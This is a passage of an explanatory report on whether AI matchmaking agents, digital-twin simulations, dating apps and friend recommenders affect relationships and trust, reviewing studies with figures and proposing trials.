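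Students' answers straight after a date, such as whether they had felt chemistry, did predict 16% to 29% of the pair-specific part. This is a fairly easy test, because feeling chemistry is close to feeling desire, but the result shows that the pair-specific part was more than random noise.

The students were also similar in age, so a service with more varied members could do some useful sorting by age or religion. And a four-minute conversation can't show who would be happy together in ten years. Still, if the useful information appears only once two people talk, software might do better by simulating the conversation than by comparing profiles.

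### Twins of 710 people

In November 2026, Ye, Chen and colleagues, the team behind Cognibit, tested this idea on a collection of 1,656 video calls between strangers (*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*). Each call lasted at least 25 minutes, and afterwards people rated how much they liked their partner on a scale from 1 to 7.

The researchers set aside 355 calls between 710 people and built a twin of each person from that person's other calls. Each twin was a language model given a description of its owner's age, sex, education and personality, plus three excerpts of the owner's speech. The twins of each pair then talked to each other, and each twin answered the same question about liking. Each pair talked four times in each of four versions of the twins, for a total of 5,680 simulated conversations.

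To score the predictions, the researchers ranked the 355 pairs by predicted liking and by real liking, averaged over the two people in each pair, and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation with real liking |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.242 |
| Simulated conversation between the twins | 0.277 |
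| Transcript of the real conversation | 0.321 |
| Questionnaires and past ratings | 0.330 |
| Simulated conversation, questionnaires and past ratings, with a learned judging step | 0.378 |

The simulated conversations did almost as well as the real transcripts, with no statistically significant difference. The correlation disappeared when the researchers substituted a different pair's simulated conversation, so what the twins said to each other mattered. But the language model was not very good at judging real conversations either. It read about 1,300 words of each, with no access to tone of voice or facial expressions.

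A simple statistical formula did slightly better than either kind of conversation. It combined the questionnaires with ratings from each person's other calls, which show how much that person usually likes others and how much others like them. These correspond to Ines's generosity and Leo's popularity, so a broker could use them without simulating anything.

After the researchers allowed for the formula's predictions, the twins' simulated conversations still had a correlation of 0.156 with real liking. This is the best evidence so far that software can predict something specific to a pair before they meet. It isn't conclusive, because the formula had only one to three past ratings per person, too few to measure generosity or popularity accurately.

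The twins were poor at telling which person in a pair liked the other more. In the 223 pairs who gave each other different ratings, they picked correctly only 53% to 54% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. A matchmaker needs to be able to tell, because a date succeeds only if both people enjoy it.

Attempts to make the twins talk more like their owners backfired. When Ye and colleagues combined two methods, the correlation fell from 0.277 to 0.094. These twins repeated whole sentences in 69% of their conversations, while the real people never did.

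A learned judging step worked better. The researchers used 574 other real calls to fit a formula that predicted the owner's rating from the owner's questionnaire, the owner's past ratings, and the twin's answers to seven questions, such as whether it had felt liked. This raised the correlation to 0.378, but some of the improvement came from making better use of the past ratings. In a stricter comparison, the judging step improved on the simpler formula by 0.059 with the twin's answers and by 0.022 without them. The test the researchers had chosen in advance to measure the value of those answers narrowly missed statistical significance.

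The simulations did much worse when people had something to bargain over. In a pilot with 1,030 pairs who had negotiated over camping supplies, the model's estimates from the real talks had a correlation of 0.523 with how much the pair liked each other afterwards. For negotiations between twins, the correlation was 0.159, below the 0.227 from a simple formula based on information from before the talks. How people feel after bargaining probably depends on what each side offered and refused, and the twins did not reproduce those offers and refusals well. If Tom's and Ines's twins haggled over the rent, the result would be a poor guide to how the two of them would get on when haggling themselves.

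### What the correlation is worth

Suppose Ines has ten candidates and meets the one whose twin gets on best with hers. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of ten is about 1.54 standard deviations above average. In the twin study, the standard deviation of a pair's average liking was about 0.89 points. Treating the rank correlation as an ordinary one, her expected gain is:

0.277 × 1.54 × 0.89 = 0.38 points

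She could expect a rating of about 6.4 instead of the average 6.0, or about 6.5 with the learned judging step. If she had only two candidates, the twins would pick the better one about 59% of the time, or 62% with the judging step.

These figures are probably too high. Ratings can't go above 7, which limits how much better the best candidate can be. Some of the correlation also exists because some people like almost everyone, and that doesn't help any one person choose between candidates.

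A gain of this size may still be worth having, because simulating ten conversations is much easier than meeting ten people. But it is too small to justify ruling someone out. Ye and colleagues say that people should treat a twin's recommendation as a hint and confirm it by meeting. The participants were having a friendly video call, and most liked whoever they were paired with. There may be more room for improvement in dating, but the study did not test dating.

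### Simulated speed dates and divorces

Two 2025 studies using records of speed dates at Columbia University reported encouraging results. In *CogniPair*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) built agents to represent 551 of the participants. Their software predicted matches with 77.8% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for the best alternative.

That figure relied on preferences recorded at every stage of the original study. With only the preferences people stated before their dates, which are all a matchmaker would have, accuracy fell to 58.9%. The alternatives tested were other ways of using language models, rather than a simple statistical formula like the one that did so well in the later twin study. Accuracy is also a generous measure, because most speed dates don't lead to a match, so always predicting "no" would usually be right.

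The team also showed 20 people recordings of their twins on simulated dates. Participants agreed with their twin's choices 74% of the time. They might have agreed less often if they had chosen before learning what the twin had decided.

Shang, Yan and Liu (2025) included logistic regression, a standard statistical method, in *Love First, Know Later*. They had one language model simulate each date and another, the "love observer", rate how it went. One of their measures, AUC, is the chance that a couple who matched gets a higher score than a couple who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other, F1, combines the share of predicted matches that were real with the share of real matches that the method found.

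| Test | Measure | Simulation | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed dating, using information from before the date | F1 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Speed dating, using information from before the date | AUC | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Divorce | F1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Divorce | AUC | 0.92 | 1.00 |

On speed dating, the simulation and logistic regression performed about equally well. The simulation looked much better when compared with a simple measure of how similar two people were, but that measure had an AUC of only 0.54. When information from the date itself was added, the simulation beat logistic regression on F1, 0.67 to 0.61, but a matchmaker wouldn't have that information when deciding whom to introduce.

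The simulation, which modeled how couples would handle critical moments such as a conflict over careers, predicted divorce less accurately than logistic regression did. Logistic regression separated the divorced from the married perfectly, which suggests that the questionnaire answers made the outcome almost obvious. The people in the data had also already married, so the test provides little evidence about whether software can choose between strangers.

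Shang and colleagues also prove that their predictions would become accurate as the model's imitation of people approached perfection. They assume that a few critical moments decide a relationship and that people respond to those moments consistently. The proof doesn't show how close current models are to imitating anyone that well.

### Markets made up of agents

Even a perfect judge of compatibility would have to decide who meets whom when several people want the same partner. Economists have studied this problem since 1962, when David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a method in which people on one side propose and each person on the other side holds on to the best offer so far. The result is stable, meaning that no two people would both rather be with each other than with their own partners.

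*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested whether language models acting for people need such rules. Five agents on one side of a market, such as job seekers, had to pair up with five on the other, such as companies. Fixed procedures generally produced more stable and efficient matches than free negotiation between the agents. Under the Gale–Shapley method and a variant of it, the agents also reported their preferences honestly much more often than people had in comparable experiments.

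This suggests that a broker with good rules could share out introductions sensibly. But the researchers gave each agent its preferences, so the study doesn't show whether an agent can work out whom its user would like. If Ines's agent honestly reports the wrong preferences, the procedure will give her a match who suits those preferences instead of her own.

In *From Preference to Reciprocity*, Fan, Nie and colleagues (2026) also had language models form the preferences. In their simulation of a Chinese marriage market, agents for 50 men and 50 women met a few candidates at a time and learned from rejections who was likely to accept them. The resulting couples scored 56.01 on a measure of how much partners valued each other, 2% higher than the 54.87 under Gale–Shapley. But the matches were less stable, with an average of 16 pairs of people who would have preferred each other to the partners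 they got.

The researchers then gave one man at a time information from earlier simulations about who tends to accept whom, though others could still reject him. Of the 50 men they tested, 11 ended up with a partner they preferred, 13 did worse and 26 saw no change.

Fan and colleagues checked their agents' preferences against a survey experiment on what Chinese people want in a spouse, rather than against real couples. This is a weak test of who will get on because, as Joel and colleagues point out, the qualities people say they want only loosely match the ones that attract them in person.

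### When people believe the score

A broker's prediction can also come true because people believe it. The dating site OkCupid calculated match scores from users' answers to questions. *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014) describes an experiment in which the site told pairs with a real score of 30% that their score was 90%. These users sent more first messages and were more likely to exchange four messages, OkCupid's threshold for a real conversation.

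The site then did the reverse, telling good matches that they were bad. Wade (2014) explains in *Does Homogamy Matter* that in the full test, pairs with real scores of 30%, 60% or 90% were shown one of those three scores at random, so the score they saw was wrong two thirds of the time. Conversations were most likely when a pair was a good match and had been told so, so the real score made some difference. But Rudder concluded that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth".

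That is a strong conclusion from the evidence Rudder gives. In his post, he doesn't say how many people took part or how uncertain the results are, and four messages are far less than a relationship. Some users may have kept writing to someone who bored them because they trusted the site. The same pattern seemed to appear in exchanges of contact details, though he says those data were noisier.

Even so, the experiment makes it harder to judge a broker by its own records. OkCupid found that couples with high scores had longer conversations and more often exchanged contact details, but those couples had seen their scores. An operator that shows people a compatibility score, or a written summary of why they should get on, would record some successes even if it paired them at random.

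The effect isn't necessarily bad for users. If a false score makes two people friendlier at the start, they may discover real reasons to like each other. Relying on the score to decide whether a stranger is safe is more dangerous. Believing that Ines is reliable might make Tom more welcoming, but it doesn't ensure that his rent gets paid.

### A trial that would settle it

Two people may get on because the software chose well or because they were told they were a good match. To separate these effects, a matchmaker could introduce some pairs on its software's recommendation and others at random, then follow them all for a year. Random pairs would still have to meet basic requirements such as age and distance. Everyone would agree beforehand that some introductions would be random, but nobody would know which. Surveys of couples who met through apps can't replace such a trial because they have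 no comparable group of random introductions.

The researchers would also have to count the pairs who never met, or the software could look good because its failures had dropped out. After a year, they would ask each pair whether they were still in touch, and whether they would lend each other money or hand over a spare key. Such follow-up is feasible. Eastwick, Joel and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Romantic Interest during Early Relationship Development*, had 208 single people report on 1,065 potential partners over seven months.

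Two additions would make the trial more informative. Researchers could have the software recommend Leo to some women and assign him to others at random. Comparing the two groups would rule out his popularity as the explanation. They could also tell half of the pairs in each group that the software had recommended them, whether or not it had, provided that participants had agreed that they might be misled. That would measure how much of the benefit came from believing they had been recommended.

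The trial would need to be large but feasible. Suppose 10% of random pairs are still in touch after a year, compared with 13% of recommended ones. Researchers would need about 1,770 pairs in each group, or 3,540 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At the rate Amata says it arranges first dates, it could supply that many pairs in less than two months.

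## Do relationships arranged by software turn out weaker?

Some people expect AI brokers to change very little, because a broker affects how two people meet, but the two then judge each other for themselves. Village matchmakers arranged many marriages, and the couples still had to find out who was patient and who was careless with money. Once Tom and Ines have shared a kitchen for a year, it should hardly matter whether Maya or an app suggested they meet.

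If that is right, relationships that began through software should go about as well as others. The personal agents from Meta and OpenAI are only a few months old, too new for a long-term test. The longest records come from dating sites and apps, and from friend recommenders, the features on Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn that suggest people to connect with. Both leave the talking to their users. But an agent may hold the first conversation and still be writing its user's messages years later, so it could affect far more than the first meeting.

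### How couples meet

*Disintermediating your friends* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2019) uses national surveys from 2009 and 2017 in which Americans wrote about how they met their partner. The table gives the share of heterosexual couples who met in each way, by the year they met.

| How the couple met | 1995 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 2% | 39% |
| Through friends | 33% | 20% |
| Through family | 15% | 7% |
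| Through or as coworkers | 19% | 11% |
| In a bar or restaurant | 19% | 27% |

A couple can appear in more than one row. The apparent rise of bars and restaurants as meeting places comes entirely from couples who met online and then had their first date in one. Among same-sex couples who met in 2017, about 65% met online.

Online dating has mostly brought strangers together. Rosenfeld and colleagues considered whether it would instead strengthen existing ties, as the telephone did when Americans used it mostly to call people they already knew. But in the 2017 survey, 89.5% of the couples who met online had been strangers. Introductions over the internet by friends or other third parties also became rarer, falling from 11.2% of the couples who met online in the 2009 survey to 3.7% in the 2017 survey. The surveys included only 179 and 323 such couples, but the fall is too large to be likely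 by chance.

Later data show the same pattern. In a newer wave of the survey, more than half of couples who met in 2021 did so online, and 15% through friends, according to *Most American Couples Meet Online, Survey Shows* in Daily Citizen, from the Christian advocacy group Focus on the Family. *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love*, a 2025 study of 50 countries by Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues, put the online share at 50% in the United States and 29% overall for 2023. The American figure is rough because the study recruited only about 200 people per country.

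Meeting "online" also covers much more than matchmaking. *Online partnering and family related outcomes in Germany* (Danielsbacka, Tanskanen and Billari, 2020) uses a German survey in which 21% of people with a new partner in 2015–16 had met them online. Only 8% had used a partner-finding service, while 13% had met through social networks or chat rooms, where software may have had no part in choosing the pair.

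Rosenfeld told Stanford News in 2019 that people "trust the new dating technology more and more". He was describing trust in a way of meeting people, not in the people they meet.

### How the couples fare

The most favourable large study, published in 2013 by the psychologist John Cacioppo and colleagues, surveyed 19,131 Americans who had married between 2005 and 2012. About 6% of those who met online had separated or divorced, compared with 7.6% of those who met offline, and the online group was slightly more satisfied. University of Chicago News' *Meeting online leads to happier, more enduring marriages* lists advance screening and the large number of possible partners among the explanations. The dating company eHarmony paid for the survey, but Cacioppo called the effects of where people meet "understandably quite small" in Medical Xpress' *Meeting online leads to happier, more enduring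 marriages, study finds* (2013).

Kowal and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who met their partners online reported weaker relationships than people who met offline. Their sample included 6,646 people in relationships, and the main comparison covered relationships that began in 2010 or later. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 4.20 for people who met online and 4.28 for people who met offline. The gaps in intimacy, passion and commitment were 0.06 to 0.08 points.

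The paper also gives the satisfaction gap as 0.43 standard deviations, which would be much more serious but is hard to reconcile with the averages. A gap of 0.08 points equals 0.43 standard deviations only if the standard deviation is about 0.19, so nearly everyone would have had to give the same answer. The paper's regression estimate of 0.09 seems a better guide to the size of the effect.

Both studies also had to deal with selection, since nobody assigned people to meet online. People who meet online may differ from those who meet offline in personality, or in how much they want to settle down. Break-ups cause a further problem for surveys of current couples. Suppose 100 couples meet online and 100 meet offline, and in each group half would rate their relationship 5 and half would rate it 3. If 40 of the unhappy offline couples separate but only 20 of the unhappy online ones do, the remaining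 offline couples average 4.67 and the online ones 4.25, so offline couples look happier even though the two groups began the same.

Kowal and colleagues tried to correct for this by weighting people by age, gender, social status and length of relationship, and the gap remained. But weighting the answers of couples who are still together can't show how couples who have separated would have answered.

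The German study, by Danielsbacka and colleagues, used eight yearly rounds of interviews with 8,177 people from three age groups. In the youngest group, born in 1991–93, those who met online were less satisfied, but the gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for personality. This suggests that the difference came partly from the kind of people who meet online. Those who met online also separated more often, even after that adjustment. The two older groups showed no difference in satisfaction or separation.

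Other studies mostly find no gap between couples who met online and couples who met offline. Kowal and colleagues list several, including *The demography of swiping right*, on couples in Switzerland. In follow-ups of the Americans first surveyed in 2009, how couples met affected neither the quality of their relationship nor whether they broke up. The only difference was that heterosexual couples who met online married sooner.

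The Institute for Family Studies, an American institute that promotes marriage, surveyed young married adults. According to its *Couples Around the World Who Met In Real Life Are Happier*, 61% of those who met online said they were very happy, compared with 65% who met through friends, 73% who met at school and 76% who met at church or other religious activities. The institute sees this as a case for meeting in traditional ways. But the figure for meeting through friends, which online dating has largely replaced, was only 4 points higher than the figure for meeting online. Couples who meet at church usually share a faith, which may explain more than the place does.

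This evidence suggests that how a couple met makes little difference to their satisfaction years later. But satisfaction is not the same as trust, and these comparisons did not measure how much partners relied on each other.

### Effects on couples who never used the software

Dating services may also affect relationships they did not arrange. *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?* (Ershov, Fong and Yildirim, 2026) compared American counties in two periods. Between 2002 and 2013, when online daters mostly used websites, a 1% rise in dating sessions led to 0.5% more divorces the following year. Between 2017 and 2023, when they used phone apps, a 1% rise led to 0.40% fewer marriages and 0.33% fewer divorces.

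A county could have high dating app use simply because many single people live there. Ershov and colleagues therefore used only the part of each county's dating activity that they could predict from activity 20 to 100 kilometres away. They assumed that more users nearby make an app more useful but don't otherwise affect local marriages. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, because neighbouring counties often share an economy and much else.

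Older users accounted for most of the extra divorces in the website era. Ershov and colleagues suggest that easier searching gave people better alternatives and encouraged some to leave their marriages. If so, the view that little changes is too narrow, because it covers only the pairs a broker introduces. If Ines were married, her dating app might be a greater risk to her marriage than to a relationship she started through it.

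### What happens when a couple has no friends in common

Friends who introduce two people can vouch for both, and they often hear what happens afterwards. Suppose Ines meets Leo through friends, and they have six friends in common. If he treats her badly and each friend independently has a 25% chance of hearing about it, there is an 82% chance that at least one of them will (1 − 0.75⁶). If they had met as strangers on an app, she could tell her own friends, but they wouldn't know him and he would have no reason to worry about their opinion.

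Couples who stay together usually come to share friends, so they are least accountable during the first few dates, when they also know least about each other. Surveys of established couples largely miss this period. If Leo lies to Ines on their second date and she never sees him again, those surveys won't count them as an unhappy couple. Online dating could make people behave noticeably worse towards strangers without lowering the satisfaction of those who end up together.

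Shared friends also have drawbacks. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that an app user can block someone who sends a rude message before they meet, whereas a friend's friend is hard to avoid for good. People can also date more discreetly when their friends are not involved. A dating company can do some of what friends would do by banning offenders, but only if someone reports them.

Friends may also help a couple later. Kowal and colleagues cite research in which couples who met online received less support from the people around them. An agent that introduces two strangers could reduce this problem by suggesting they meet each other's friends early, but a company that wants to remain their intermediary has little reason to program it that way.

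### Recommending friends of friends

Unlike dating apps, friend recommenders mostly suggest people who already share contacts with the user. When two people with a common contact connect, they complete a triangle, which increases the network's closure.

Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, compared the four weeks before and after Twitter introduced "Who to Follow" in July 2010, and found that new follows per day rose by 22%. The share of new follows that completed at least one triangle rose from 72% to 75%, and the median number of triangles each one completed rose from five to seven. Facebook's "People You May Know" had a larger effect in New Orleans. Malik and Pfeffer (2016), in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, report that it nearly doubled new ties per day and raised the average number of triangles per new tie by 63%.

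On Twitter, the feature also helped popular people most. Accounts with at least 100,000 followers gained new ones about 50% faster than before, while those with fewer than 10,000 gained them about 15% faster. Su and colleagues show that this can happen even if the software does not favour popular accounts unduly. If it suggests friends of friends at random, then approximately:

Chance of suggesting person *j* = followers of *j* ÷ all follows in the network

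An account with ten times as many followers therefore gets ten times as many suggestions, which adds the same percentage to everyone's follower count. But popular accounts were already growing more slowly. Suppose suggestions add 0.05% a day to every account. The most popular accounts, which were growing by 0.1% a day, would then grow 50% faster, while accounts with a few hundred followers, which were growing by 0.3% a day, would grow only 17% faster. Users also accepted suggestions to follow the most popular accounts at more than three times the average rate.

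These extra triangles may not create much accountability. Someone who follows a singer because a friend does completes a triangle, but the singer won't hear if the friend behaves badly. The share of new follows that the other person returned also fell, from 38% to 36%. Facebook friendships are mutual, so the triangles there are more likely to connect people who know one another.

People are more likely to connect when they have a contact in common, even a slight one. *Tendencies toward triadic closure* describes a field experiment by Eckles, Rand and Mosleh in which some users already had a tie to an account that followed the person they might connect with. This shared contact made them 35% more likely to form the tie, and the effect was larger if they had interacted more with the shared account. It was still much smaller than earlier studies without random assignment had implied. One reason,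 according to MIT Sloan, is that friends of friends also meet at the same barbecues, so they might have connected anyway.

More recent work tests what happens over longer periods, mostly by simulation. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025), recommendations made networks denser and more clustered, and the effect roughly doubled from early to late in the runs. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023) found that suggesting friends of friends at first reduced inequality in how many connections people had, then made it much greater. A trial of a few weeks could therefore suggest that a recommender helps less popular people when it will eventually hurt them. Some effects also lasted after the researchers turned the recommendations off.

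*Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024) reports an audit of Twitter. Test accounts that followed the platform's suggestions ended up with denser, more reciprocal networks and more popular contacts than accounts that relied on other users' endorsements. The higher reciprocity differs from the trend in 2010, perhaps because the audit compared two ways of finding contacts rather than the periods before and after a launch. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found that only some recommendation algorithms favour people who are already popular, so operators have some choice over whether theirs does.

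### Weak ties and new jobs on LinkedIn

The largest experiments on software introductions took place on LinkedIn. Between 2015 and 2019, the company randomly assigned more than 20 million members to different versions of its "People You May Know" feature. Some versions led members to form more ties with people who shared many of their contacts, and others led them to form more ties with people who shared few. In 2022 a team from LinkedIn, Harvard, Stanford and MIT used the results to test the sociologist Mark Granovetter's claim that acquaintances are more useful than close friends for finding work because they hear about different jobs.

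The team measured the strength of a tie partly by the contacts two people had in common:

Strength = *M* ÷ (*D*₁ + *D*₂ − *M* − 2)

Here *M* is the number of mutual contacts, and *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the two people's total numbers of contacts. If Tom has 100 contacts, Ines has 102 and they share ten, the strength of their tie is 10/190, or about 5%. The team also counted messages between each pair. It counted a job move when someone joined a company at least a year after a contact had reported working there, provided that the two had been connected for at least a year.

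When tie strength was measured by mutual contacts, moderately weak ties helped people change jobs the most. The chance of a move rose with the number of mutual contacts up to about ten, then fell. When tie strength was measured by messages exchanged, the weakest ties helped most. Weak ties were more helpful in industries that rely heavily on software, and strong ties in industries that rely on it less.

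The definition required only that both people worked at the same company, one after the other, so a contact might have done nothing to bring about the move. Still, members got different versions at random, so differences in how much people like networking can't explain the result.

Simple correlations in the same records suggested that strong ties led to more job moves, but the randomized experiment reversed that conclusion. Most research on online couples has only correlations, so its findings of small effects in both directions might just as easily hide a real effect as reflect none.

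The experiments also show that an introduction can be valuable without producing much trust. Telling an acquaintance about a job opening takes almost no effort, and the acquaintance can check the advertisement, but taking in a lodger is riskier. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), which surveyed 19,923 American users through choice experiments, found that people valued weak ties more on LinkedIn and X but strong ties more on Facebook and Instagram. An AI broker that helps people find jobs through acquaintances may do little for people who want a friend.

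### What carries over to AI agents

The record of online couples is most relevant to AI matchmakers that arrange a date and then leave the couple alone. Two people who meet through Known and keep seeing each other will soon know far more about each other than its interview could reveal, so there is no strong reason to expect them to be much less happy after five years than a couple who met on an older app. Their first date might differ more, because they could not message each other beforehand.

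The argument that people judge for themselves after the first meeting assumes that they can see how the other person behaves. Dating apps and friend recommenders interfered little with that, but an agent that stays involved can. If Leo's agent chooses the presents he gives Ines and writes his apologies, she may still be learning about the agent in the third year of their relationship.

Twitter's effect on popularity only partly applies here. A singer can gain a million followers without meeting any of them, but Leo can date only a few people at a time. A service could also limit how many introductions each person receives, which would spread them more evenly.

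Agents could raise or lower closure, depending on the information they use. An agent with access to Ines's address book could look for people her friends know, as Facebook does, while one that has only interviewed her would mostly have to suggest strangers. Mutual friends are also more useful if they are personally involved. Ines might call Maya to ask what Tom is like, and Maya would feel some responsibility for her answer. If Ines's agent asks Maya's agent instead, Maya may not know that her agent has recommended Tom on her behalf.

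People also had to click before a friend recommender's suggestion became a connection. An agent that can send and accept invitations without asking might create ties much faster than Twitter did, including many that neither person has thought about. The number of connections would then be a poor measure of how many relationships people have.

### What a follow-up would have to compare

None of these studies followed people introduced by an AI agent. To find out whether agents weaken relationships, researchers would need to separate the introduction from what the agent does afterwards. A matchmaking service could introduce all its pairs the same way, then randomly assign them to three groups. In the first, people would write to each other themselves from the start. In the second, their agents would hold the first conversation and then stop. In the third, the agents would keep drafting messages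 and making arrangements for a year.

If all three groups did equally well, that would strongly support the view that little changes. If only the last group did worse, the cause would be continuing to speak through agents, and operators could fix it by having the agents step back.

The researchers could study the effect of shared friends in the same trial. They can't randomly give people friends in common, but some pairs will already have them. They could tell half of those pairs which friends they share, and tell the other half nothing, to see whether knowing makes people behave better on early dates. The study should also include couples introduced by friends as a rough benchmark, though people with helpful friends may already be easier to get on with.

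The researchers would count every pair from the start and question them after a year, as in the trial of matchmaking software outlined earlier. They would also ask how many friends each pair now shared and whether either person had confided in the other. They could then stop the agents for a month to see which pairs lost touch without them.

A longer study would need to recruit many more people than it hoped to have at the end. *How Couples Meet and Stay Together 2017 (HCMST 2017)* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2023) describes a survey that began with 3,510 Americans in 2017 and still had 1,722, or 49%, in 2022. Most of the others had left the survey company's panel rather than refused to answer. The survey also asked people without a partner about their last one. A study of AI agents should do the same, because couples who separated may have the most to say about whether they could trust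 each other.

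## Does the effect reach trust in people at large?

Tom may trust Ines less because an agent writes her messages, but still trust strangers as much as before. In a study by Dvorak and colleagues, players trusted a partner less because ChatGPT was deciding, which was a change in how they treated that partner. To show that AI brokers affect trust in people at large, researchers would have to test the same people later, with strangers and without any AI.

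Trust in a particular person can rise while trust in people at large falls, or the other way round. Ratings seem to have made CouchSurfing members less close to the people they stayed with, but they may also have made members more willing to stay with strangers. A strict guarantee might lead people to trust each other fully while it lasts but leave them warier of everyone else afterwards.

### What people did when the protection ended

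Kuwabara (2015) tested this in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* by giving people different kinds of protection and then taking it away. Over several days, 101 students hired workers in an online market. In each round, a student had 10 points and could spend them on work at one point an hour. Each hour of good work returned three points, and each hour of bad work returned half a point. Workers earned twice as much for bad work as for good.

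After eight rounds, Kuwabara told the students that their market had run out of workers. They then spent three rounds in a different market, with new workers and no protection.

| Protection in the first eight rounds | Hours bought while it lasted | Hours bought from new workers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 3 to 4 out of 10 | The benchmark for the other groups |
| A contract that usually fined workers for bad work | Nearly all 10 | Significantly fewer than the benchmark |
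| The same worker every round | More than with no protection | About the same as the benchmark |
| Ratings from other clients | More than with no protection, but fewer than with the same worker | About 1.6 more than the benchmark |

The contract produced the most trust while it was in force and the least once it was gone. Dealing with the same worker did not increase trust in new workers, as Yamagishi's theory predicts. Only the students who had used ratings later trusted strangers more than students who had never had any protection did.

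Kuwabara also had 83 students play the workers, to see whether protection made people more trustworthy. The pattern was similar but weaker. Once the protection ended, workers who had been rated did more good work than the unprotected group had done in its final rounds or across all its rounds. But they did no better than that group had done in its first three rounds. He cautiously concludes that ratings may not raise trustworthiness but can stop it from falling as far as it does after a contract.

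Kuwabara also checked whether the contract group lost trust only because the sudden change felt so risky. This test used new students and a weaker contract, which fined bad work half the time instead of 90% of the time. Students now bought about as many hours under the contract as under the ratings, so both groups faced a similar change. The ratings group still trusted new workers more afterwards.

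A day or two later, 62 of these students answered questions about whether most people are honest and trustworthy. The ratings group averaged 5.01 on a seven-point scale and the contract group 4.10. The gap is about two thirds of a standard deviation, more than three times the effect of a conversation in Germany Talks. But this survey had no unprotected group, so some or all of the gap may come from contracts lowering trust rather than ratings raising it.

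### Remembering an eBay score

Kuwabara then studied people who had used a real rating system. He recruited 475 people with eBay accounts and kept 413 after removing those whose information was missing or incorrect. He randomly assigned some to report their eBay ratings and think about how they had earned them before playing the investment game, and the rest to play first.

Among people who had just thought about their ratings, those with more positive ratings sent more money to a stranger and returned more. Ratings earned as a buyer were associated with sending more, and ratings earned as a seller with returning more. This makes sense, because a buyer has to trust the seller and a seller has to honour that trust. Among people who played the game before thinking about their ratings, ratings made no significant difference.

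This is weaker evidence than the market experiments. Kuwabara did not assign people their ratings or directly test whether the two groups differed. A rough calculation from his figures suggests that the difference is statistically significant for trustworthiness but not for trust. The results also imply that using eBay has little lasting effect on how people treat strangers unless something reminds them of eBay.

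### Why ratings might work differently from contracts

Kuwabara's explanation is that ratings enforce honesty less directly than contracts do. A contract punishes a cheat directly, but a bad rating hurts a seller only if other buyers notice it and go elsewhere, so a buyer who relies on ratings still takes some risk. When the deal goes well, the buyer can conclude that they are a trusting person, and not just that they were protected. Ratings are also mostly positive, so people learn from them that others approve of how they behave.

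In the experiment with the weaker contract, students in both groups bought about the same number of hours, so they were apparently willing to take similar risks, but their trust afterwards differed. Something besides the amount of risk must therefore affect trust too, plausibly the approval that ratings convey. Kuwabara did not measure how students saw themselves, so his explanation is still a conjecture.

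The workers in the first experiment were also simulated, and they always did good work. Bohnet and Huck (2004), whose study Kuwabara describes, used real people on both sides. When they removed a reputation system, trust fell to the level of people who had never had one, but no lower. Their system showed only a partner's previous move, and people rarely cooperated more than half the time. Ratings may therefore raise trust in strangers only where nearly everyone behaves well. Kuwabara also followed his students for a few days at most.

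### Is a private score a reputation or a contract?

An AI broker may keep a record of how people behave and show it to nobody. Suppose Tom's broker scores lodgers for reliability and stops recommending anyone whose score falls too low. For a lodger who knows the rule, this system is much closer to Kuwabara's contract than to his ratings. If Ines pays late, she loses access automatically, and no landlord gets to decide whether to give her another chance. She also never sees a good score when she pays on time, which might have made her think of herself as trustworthy.

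If Ines doesn't know about the score, it only screens lodgers and can't give her a reason to pay. Unless Tom realises that the broker has removed the bad lodgers, he may conclude that most lodgers are honest and trust the next one he meets outside the service too much.

A compatibility score such as Cognibit's carries no penalties, so it should have neither of the effects Kuwabara found unless users start to treat it as a guarantee.

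Researchers could test a private score by adding a group to Kuwabara's market. In this group, workers who did bad work would get fewer clients. Clients would know this but would not see anyone's score. If they then trusted new workers less than clients in the unprotected group did, the score would be affecting trust the way a contract does.

### Generous bots that pass for people

People may also learn the wrong lesson about strangers if they don't know which ones are software. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues studied this in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, using a game with 675 participants. In each round, a "selector" had 10 points and could ask each of two candidates a question. The selector then either kept the points or gave them to one of the candidates. The experimenters tripled the gift to 30, and the chosen candidate returned as much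 as they liked.

Some groups contained only people. In others, five of the ten candidates were bots run by GPT-4o, and in the first study nobody knew it. The bots returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for the people in the same groups. The bots' messages were also about two and a half times as long as the people's, so selectors could in principle have learned to spot them.

Selectors chose people 53% of the time, which is not significantly different from an even split. They underestimated what the bots would return by 5.4 points and gradually came to overestimate what people would return. In the first round, they expected people to return 11.8 points, and people returned 12.9. By the last round, they expected 13.7, and people returned only 9.7. Jiang and colleagues conclude that selectors had attributed the bots' generosity to people.

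That explains part of the gap, but more of it came from people becoming less generous. Selectors' expectations rose by only about 1.9 points, while people's returns fell by about 3.1. The bots may not have caused that fall, since over the whole game people were about as generous in mixed groups as in groups without bots. Selectors' higher expectations also did not make them more trusting in practice. They gave their points away 86% of the time in mixed groups and 93% in groups without bots, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

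In the second study, labels showed some groups which candidates were bots. Selectors avoided the bots at first, choosing people 59% of the time in the first two rounds. After learning that the bots were more generous, they chose people only 42% of the time in the last five rounds. But they did not come to think badly of people. In the final round, they expected a person to return 13.4 points, more than people in those groups returned on average. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), a later version with three experiments and 975 participants, reports the same pattern.

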